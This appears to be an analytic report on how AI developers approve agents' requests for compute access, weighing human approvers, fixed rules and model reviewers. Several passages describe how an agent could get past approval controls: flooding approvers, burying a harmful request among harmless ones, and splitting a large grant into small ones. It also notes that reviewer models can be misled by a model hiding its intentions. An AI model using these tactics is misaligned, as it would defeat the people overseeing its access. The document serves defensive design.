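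The written rules did badly because participants mostly used them to postpone decisions. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, and they chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. Of the 148 oversteps that went ahead in this group, people had approved 133 at a prompt and their "allow" rules had let through 15. A "never" rule on private data would have blocked every overstep of that kind and nothing the task required, but only 10 of 35 people chose it. The difference between written rules and per-action approval is statistically reliable, but the difference between written rules and the model's review was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

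Unlike these participants, security staff at an AI developer could study a year of past requests before writing a rule, and they should be more willing to refuse a whole category. Anthropic calls refusals of this kind hard denies. For example, a user who wants the agent to send secrets outside the company must leave the automated mode or run the command personally. A developer's software could likewise refuse every request for write access to checkpoints and give approvers no button to override it, so that they would have to take the request to the team that owns the checkpoints.

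### The dispute over routine human approval

Eric Brandwine, a vice-president and distinguished engineer at Amazon Security, argued against routine approval in an interview with the technology news site The Register. He said that people repeatedly asked to approve an agent's actions start well, "and pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job", as reported in The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention*. He compared them to nurses who respond to every alarm on their first day but, after weeks of false alarms, eventually miss a real emergency.

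Amazon instead combines fixed bans on destructive actions, a maximum set of privileges for each agent, and narrower permissions generated for each task. The person who deployed an agent remains responsible for what it does. Brandwine did not present these measures as foolproof. According to the French technology site Clubic, he said that people still make the decisions at Amazon, but that the company tries not to make them repeat the same kind of decision.

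In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated the problem Brandwine describes. A guard program decides which of a coding agent's actions to send to a person, whose reliability falls after a set number of reviews. With that number set at 25, sending every action to the person let 57% of the dangerous actions through, while sending 64% of actions let 42% of the dangerous ones through. As Turan acknowledges, this result follows from the assumed fatigue. It does not measure how people behave.

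Turan also had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk. Their agreement on which actions were risky scored 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Human approvers may disagree just as much if their company has not told them what to refuse.

The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, drawing on the Financial Times, reports that Amazon began requiring a senior engineer to sign off on AI-assisted code changes by less experienced staff after a series of outages. Amazon maintained that only one incident involved AI tools directly, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*. In that case, an engineer had followed bad advice that an AI agent had drawn from an outdated internal page. The rule is compatible with Brandwine's view if senior engineers review a few important changes,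 but they will face the same problem as the nurses in his example if they have to sign off on dozens a day.

The main argument for keeping human approvers is that software cannot know everything a decision depends on. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* argues that some decisions depend on facts nobody has written down, which even a perfect model could not infer. For example, another team on a cluster might plan to start training from the shared checkpoints tomorrow. An approver may not know this either, but can ask the team.

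The paper also argues from industry practice. In April 2026, 15 of the 21 agent systems it covers asked people to approve actions as they arose, and none relied on a model alone to decide whether an action was safe. That argument has weakened since August, when Anthropic made automated review the default for most Claude Code subscribers.

Brandwine's objection is strongest when people make many similar decisions, and the argument from missing facts is strongest when each decision is unusual. An approver who sees all 40 of the invented company's requests makes many similar decisions, while one who sees only the six that fall outside fixed limits makes mostly unusual ones.

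### A model inside an offline process

An AI reviewer can conflict with the purpose of offline issuance. If the reviewer's approval is enough to get a request signed, a model determines what the offline machine signs, even though no model can reach the signing key.

A reviewer built on the same model as the requester may also share its blind spots. If the research agent doesn't see that write access could damage other teams' work, the reviewer may not see it either. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, studied how often AI products review their own work on the code-hosting site GitHub. Only 8.8% of the AI-written code changes they identified had received a detectable AI review. Of the 248,641 that had, 208,145 were reviewed by the same product that wrote them. The same product can run on different underlying models, and the researchers did not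 measure missed errors, so their data do not show that writer and reviewer shared blind spots. An automated reviewer can also be misled, and Trębacz and colleagues warn that OpenAI's does not guarantee security or protect against a model that hides its intentions.

Simple rules avoid this conflict. A short program on the offline machine can check each grant against written limits, and staff can read the whole program and test it on past requests. As long as agents cannot edit the limits, the program can safely grant small standard requests as well as refuse dangerous ones. Fixed limits can still have gaps. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that Anthropic favours fixed limits over relying solely on prompts or a model's own safeguards. It also reports that Anthropic had to revise some of its designs after failures, including failures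 through network routes it had deliberately left open.

Letting a separate model grant requests would save approvers the most time. A developer could limit the danger by capping what the model may grant. For example, the offline machine might accept the model's approval only for grants of up to eight GPUs for four hours, without access to shared storage. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a similar arrangement, in which a reviewer replaces the person's approval but the agent's sandbox and its limits stay in place. But if every grant within the cap is safe enough for a model to approve, a fixed rule could approve it too. The model then helps only by refusing some of those requests, which doesn't require the power to grant.

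A reviewer that can refuse requests but never grant them fits offline issuance much better. It can run on the ordinary network because none of its outputs can cause the offline machine to sign anything. If it fails completely, the approver receives the same requests as they would without it. However, it would delay some legitimate work. At the 0.4% false-alarm rate from Anthropic's internal test, it would wrongly stop about one of the invented company's requests every six working days.

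But this kind of reviewer hardly reduces the approver's workload, since a person must still decide on everything it passes. The approver may also examine each request less closely, knowing that it has already passed a check. Fixed rules are therefore needed to reduce the number of requests.

It is probably best to have rules on the offline machine settle standard requests, a model refuse some of the others, and a person decide the rest. The person's main job would then be to catch what the rules and the model miss, so a developer should test its approvers with harmful requests that its own software has wrongly passed. Anthropic's testers caught 6 of 116 such requests. A developer whose approvers do no better is relying almost entirely on its software.

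## Limiting what a wrong approval can do

Some harmful requests will get past both the software and the approver, however well a company arranges the two. The damage they do in a year depends on four things:

expected harm = requests per year × share harmful × share missed × average harm per wrong grant

The hypothetical company receives 40 requests a day, or 10,000 over a year of 250 working days. If 0.1% of them are harmful, the approvers face ten harmful requests a year. If they catch 13.6% of these, the same rate as Anthropic's testers, they wrongly approve about 8.6 a year.

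All these inputs are assumptions. Nobody has published the share of compute requests that are harmful. The catch rate comes from people approving coding commands and is probably too low. The harm per grant is even harder to estimate, because it is unclear how to value an overwritten checkpoint. The table counts only the computing that a wrong grant of 256 GPUs for 72 hours makes available.

| Change | Wrong grants per year | GPU-hours wrongly granted |
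|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6 | 159,000 |
| Half as many requests, with the same share harmful | 4.3 | 80,000 |
| Half the share harmful | 4.3 | 80,000 |
| Half the share missed | 4.3 | 80,000 |
| Half the GPU-hours per grant | 8.6 | 80,000 |
| Half as many requests, but only harmless ones disappear | 8.6 | 159,000 |

Halving any one factor halves the expected harm, but some are much easier to halve than others. Approvers would have to raise their catch rate from 13.6% to 56.8% to halve the share missed, while an administrator could halve the computing per grant by changing one setting from 72 hours to 36. Automatic renewal for 30 days would multiply the computing by ten, so removing it would reduce the expected harm more than halving any two of the other factors.

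Cutting requests can disappoint, as the last row shows, because removing 5,000 harmless requests leaves the same ten harmful ones. It helps only if approvers make better decisions. They should, because they have twice as long for each request and harmful requests are now more common, at one in 500. The hypothetical approver who caught 44% of harmful requests should then catch 58%.

Even approvers who caught 84% would issue 1.6 wrong grants a year. The company therefore needs to limit the harm each grant can do as well as improve its approvers' decisions.

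### Fewer requests

A company can approve a budget once for each project, much as Bristol's allocator does, and let the project's agents start jobs within it. An approver might look harder at a budget than at a single job, as Claude Code users do with plans. But one careless approval then covers everything the project runs.

Kodathala and colleagues simulated this trade-off with a button that lets a user allow similar future actions. Their software fixed the recipient and capped the amount, number of uses and duration. They tested whether an attacker could use the permission to reach a new recipient. When the simulated approver read each request but sometimes overlooked a changed recipient, the button cut the attacker's success rate from 20% to zero, because the software refused any recipient the approver had not named. When the simulated approver often approved without reading, the button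 raised the success rate from 30% to 70%. A compute budget should likewise fix the storage permissions and let only the number of processors vary, up to a cap. Approvers should spend more time on the budget than on any single job.

Which requests are dropped also matters. In another of their simulations, the approver became more likely to approve with every prompt. Attacks succeeded 35% of the time when the software requested approval for every action and 31% when it requested approval only for amounts and new payees. Most of the successful attacks under the second policy came from actions that no longer needed approval.

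Limits on pending and repeated requests are meant to stop a requester who keeps asking. In October 2026 Kodathala and colleagues reported a simulation in which an agent flooded an approver with requests during one session. Their software allowed one pending request per session and six calls a minute, merged identical retries, and locked the agent out after three refusals. These limits cut the flood's success rate from 100% to between 45% and 60%.

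The approver in that simulation was a model of a person that read the main fields of each request and missed suspicious details at rates the researchers had assumed, such as 20% for a slightly altered email address. The result shows how limits can help an approver who makes mistakes that often, but it doesn't measure how often real people wrongly approve requests.

The limits helped only partly because a requester who is locked out after three refusals still gets three tries. If each has a 20% chance of success, at least one succeeds 49% of the time. At the 1% that Weinert reports for a first login prompt, three tries succeed only 3% of the time, so a limit helps a great deal. At the testers' approval rate of 86.4%, the first request will probably succeed, so a limit hardly matters. Real login attacks also suggest that limits help only partly, since most people who accepted a fraudulent prompt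 had received no more than five.

A limit that counts refused compute requests should also count those that expire unanswered. Cisco Talos found that fraudulent prompts most often failed because nobody responded within 60 seconds.

An agent could also bury one harmful request among many harmless ones, which a limit on identical requests would not stop. Turan simulated this attack on a reviewer who tires. When the software sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, 50 harmless actions were enough to give the harmful one a 40% chance of approval. When it sent 26%, the harmful action never got through until the agent had added about 100 harmless ones. Both results follow from the fatigue that Turan assumed. Still, a cap on a project's total requests would help against this attack, as long as the company doesn't lift it whenever the project is busy.

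Kodathala and colleagues could measure flooding in seven tools for building agents. None of the seven capped the number of pending approvals, and in five, an agent could raise 20 requests at once.

### Smaller grants

Quotas, narrow roles and short expiry reduce the harm from a wrong grant even if the approver doesn't read the request. Their effect on compute use can be calculated, as long as the cluster enforces them and no agent can change them.

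A limit on each request is not enough, because a requester can split a large request into small ones. Suppose fixed rules automatically grant any request for eight GPUs for four hours. An agent that obtained 576 such grants would have the same 18,432 GPU-hours as the original request, and no person would have seen any of the requests. Kodathala and colleagues found that splitting payments this way always succeeded when the software kept no running total and never succeeded when it kept one. Their software required a fresh approval after five actions or $200 within ten minutes, even if the user had given a standing permission.

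The issuing system has to keep a running total itself. Kodathala and colleagues found that in the sample code for a Google payment protocol, a budget limited total spending only if the developer using the code stored and added up past payments. Otherwise, two payments that each fit the budget both went through, even if together they exceeded it. At a cluster, the total should cover all the agents on a project and count overlapping grants.

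Credentials can expire quickly without requiring more approval requests. For a 72-hour experiment that needs six 12-hour credentials, the company can approve the 72 hours once and let the issuing system supply each credential within that total. Automatic renewal, by contrast, sets no limit on the total time. If someone withdraws the approval, the system stops issuing credentials, so the agent loses access within 12 hours even if revoking the current credential fails.

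The behavioural scientist Gleb Tsipursky also argues for short limits in *An AI agent's biometric approval needs an expiration clock*. He writes that a permission for one defined action over five minutes is easier to audit than one that stays with the user all afternoon, though he supports this with reasoning rather than data. Expiry protects computing time much better than it protects stored models, because an agent needs only minutes to overwrite a checkpoint. To protect stored models, the company should refuse write access or give the agent its own copy.

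### Better decisions

An approver who doubts a request can ask the person responsible for the project directly. The question should go through a channel that the requester does not control, such as a phone number from the staff directory. Kodathala and colleagues describe two cases in which AI agents failed to check through an independent channel. Both come from *Agents of Chaos*, a 2026 study in which researchers tried to mislead the agents. In one, two agents rightly distrusted an email whose sender claimed to be their owner, but they checked by messaging an account that the same impostor might have controlled. In the other, an agent asked twice for confirmation before a destructive reset, and both answers came from the unauthorised person who had requested it.

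In those cases, agents were checking on people, but an approver who replies to the requester's own message makes the same mistake. The wording of the approver's question also matters. A researcher who trusts the agent may quickly say yes to "Is this request yours?" but has to think about the disputed permission to answer "Does the rerun need to overwrite checkpoints that other teams use?"

A waiting period for large grants would give people time to object. For example, the company could hold any grant above 128 GPUs for a day and notify both the project owner and the team that owns the checkpoints. The delay would make false urgency less effective, and a rested approver could look at the request again. But if nobody reads the notice, the wait only postpones a wrong grant. The wait would also make a three-day experiment take four days.

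Approvers also need authority to refuse without penalty. If the hypothetical approver gave complaints about refusals half as much weight, a wrong approval would seem 200 times as bad as a wrong refusal, rather than 100 times. At the best threshold, the approver would then catch 58% of harmful requests instead of 44%, but would also wrongly refuse about 1.4 harmless requests a day instead of 0.6. A manager who wants to catch more harmful requests this way has to accept the extra wrong refusals. Tsipursky suggests that the approval screen offer a visible way to refuse, ask a question or pass the decision to someone with different authority.

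The case for these three measures rests on reasoning and on failures in other settings, not on trials with compute approvers. Asking the project owner seems the most promising, because the owner may know something the approver doesn't.

### Faster recovery

If someone revokes a wrong grant of 256 GPUs after 12 hours instead of letting it run for 72, the agent gets a sixth of the computing time. For this to work, somebody has to notice the problem, and revocation has to end jobs that are already running as well as block new logins.

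OpenAI has a useful default for alerts during training and evaluation runs in which its more capable models use tools. It expects the team to pause the activity unless the team can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. Before OpenAI adopted this rule, its on-call staff explained away an alert about suspicious scanning in June 2026 and let the run continue. At a cluster, a 30-minute limit would hold the agent in the invented case to 128 GPU-hours after the alert, less than 1% of its grant. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the model activity being monitored. It has not published how often teams meet the limit.

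People can also review grants after they are issued, when they have better evidence than the approver had. The scheduler's records show which jobs ran, so a reviewer can see whether the agent reran the failed experiment. Reviewing grants at random would find little, because a 10% sample would include 1,000 grants a year, of which fewer than one would be wrong on average. Reviewing every grant that allows writing to shared storage would be better, preferably on the same day.

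To recover from an overwritten checkpoint, the company needs earlier versions in a place where the holder of a compute credential cannot delete them.

### Measuring the catch rate with planted requests

Planted test requests, which the issuing system blocks whatever the approver decides, let a company measure its approvers' catch rate.

Airports do something similar with software that inserts stored images of guns, bombs and knives into X-rays of real luggage (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*). Screeners at the European airport in the study caught 88% of the inserted items. At many airports, European rules require screeners who fall below a minimum to retrain and pass a test before they resume work.

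Undercover tests in the United States have produced much worse results. In 2015, investigators posing as passengers got mock explosives or banned weapons through airport security in 67 of 70 attempts, according to ABC News' *Undercover DHS tests find widespread security failures*. Kerley and Cook (2017) reported in *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports* that a source put the failure rate in a later round at about 80%.

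The 88% and the 4% measure different things. Inserted images test whether a screener recognises an object on a screen. The undercover teams tested the whole checkpoint, including its equipment and procedures, and were trying to beat it. A compute approver might likewise catch nearly every test request for ten times the usual number of GPUs but almost none that hide an extra permission in a role. The company should base its tests on the requests it most fears, and use the same mix each year if it wants to compare results.

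Approvers must also be unable to recognise the tests. Screeners rated 34% of the inserted images as unrealistic, because the object was badly placed or was somewhere no attacker would have hidden it. *Aviation Security* (2019), a US Government Accountability Office (GAO) report, compared tests run by local airport staff with the same tests run by teams from headquarters. At passenger checkpoints, screeners had higher detection rates in the local tests in all three half-year periods. A screener told GAO that staff often knew a local test was under way because the testers reused the same bag.

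A separate testing office used better methods. It chose airports at random, told the local director only shortly before starting, tested several checkpoints at once and left before word could spread. It also excluded results from officers who had already seen the same test item. An AI developer has far fewer approvers, so word will spread faster. Someone outside the approvers' team should write the tests and vary the project, the permission and the time of day.

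The number of tests depends on the precision the company wants. To estimate a catch rate p to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence, it needs roughly:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) ÷ 0.10²

The required number of tests is largest when p is 50%, which gives 97. A company that expected a rate near 13.6% would need 46, but one that doesn't know the rate should plan for 97, or about two a week for a year. Estimating the rate to within five points would take 385. Measuring each of four approvers separately to within 10 points would take 388 in total, nearly eight a week. The formula also assumes that the results are independent, so repeating one test 97 times would be much less informative than running 97 different ones.

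Tests change approvers' behaviour by making requests that they should refuse more common. With 97 tests a year, approvers should refuse about one request in 94, instead of one in 1,000. If the hypothetical approver cared as much about failing a test as about approving a real harmful request, the best threshold would catch 85% of harmful requests but wrongly refuse nearly seven harmless ones a day. The company should therefore record wrong refusals along with the catch rate, and expect the catch rate to fall if it stops testing.

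A measurement is also of little use if nobody acts on it. GAO found that since 2015 the testing office had submitted nine security weaknesses to a formal process for fixing them, and that by September 2018 the process had resolved none. In some cases, officials took up to seven months to decide which office was responsible.

### Training people who fail a test

Many companies send staff fake phishing emails and show a training page to anyone who clicks. Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, followed more than 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months and found that this training did not make people more resistant to phishing and may have made them more susceptible.

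*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, by Ho, Mirian and colleagues, reports a randomised trial with more than 19,500 staff at a Californian healthcare organisation. Over eight months, trained staff fell for test emails only 1.7 percentage points less often than untrained staff. More than half of the training sessions ended within 10 seconds. The choice of email mattered far more than training, since 1.8% of recipients fell for a message about an Outlook password and 30.8% for one about holiday policy.

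Failing a phishing test can make the next failure more likely. In *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) analysed 17 campaigns at an American university. After accounting for some people being more prone to click than others, they estimated that a click followed by training raised the chance of clicking next time by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. They suggest that failing without consequences may embolden people. Training pages that explained how to report a suspicious message, or how such messages play on emotions, largely removed the effect.

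*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) reports a more favourable result, with continuous training cutting susceptibility by 52% within six to eight months. However, the lowest failure rate came in August, when many employees were on leave, and the study did not remove every such confounder. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024) could reconcile some of these findings. It attributes the benefit of training to regular reminders of the threat, because employees rarely read the content.

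These studies tested ordinary employees for whom email security was a distraction from their work. Compute approvers will probably pay more attention, because judging requests is part of their job. But an AI developer should still use planted requests mainly for measurement and as reminders. It will rarely have enough approvers to show that training works, since Ho and colleagues calculated that they needed about 2,100 people per group to detect a five-point difference reliably.

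Employees' reports of suspicious emails were the one clear success that Lain and colleagues found. The reports helped the company detect new campaigns quickly, and employees kept reporting over long periods. Approvers could do the same if the screen let them report a suspicious request to every other approver at once.

### What the limits cost

Approvals slow research down. DORA's *Streamlining change approval*, from a Google research programme on software delivery, reports that approval by people outside a team harms delivery performance. DORA found no evidence that more formal outside review was associated with fewer failed changes. These findings are correlations, and failed software changes are usually honest mistakes, so they don't show that approval is useless against harmful requests. They do suggest that a company should not assume a slower approval process is safer.

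Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* quotes a British financial regulator's finding that review boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and that some rejected none in 2019. The regulator questioned whether the boards were effective. But the approval rate alone doesn't show what they missed, and the same is true of the 97% approval rate in Claude Code.

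People who find a process too slow will look for ways around it. Anthropic reported that in mid-2026 the share of Claude Code users with rules that skip some prompts was growing by about one percentage point a week. Zhong and colleagues found that users who auto-approved everything accepted the risk because the alternative was hundreds of prompts per session. At a cluster, researchers might share credentials, or keep finished jobs running to avoid requesting the processors again.

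An approver who grants a month of broad access to avoid further requests replaces ten 72-hour credentials with one. The single grant is worse because the agent's task may change during the month and nobody will review the access again. The formula doesn't capture this difference, because having a tenth as many requests offsets the tenfold increase in computing per request. If requests for long grants become common, the company should check whether short grants take too long to obtain.

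Finally, strict rules can shift blame onto approvers. Testers at American airports had to attribute each failure to a screener's lack of knowledge, lack of skill or failure to treat a procedure as important, and had no category for poor equipment or an unworkable procedure. GAO watched testers choose one of the three causes by default after ruling out the other two. A company that investigates a wrong compute grant this way will probably blame the person named in the log, even if the approval screen didn't show the write access. Approvers who expect that will refuse too many requests or hide their mistakes, which delays revocation. Investigators should start with what the approver saw and how many requests they had handled that day.
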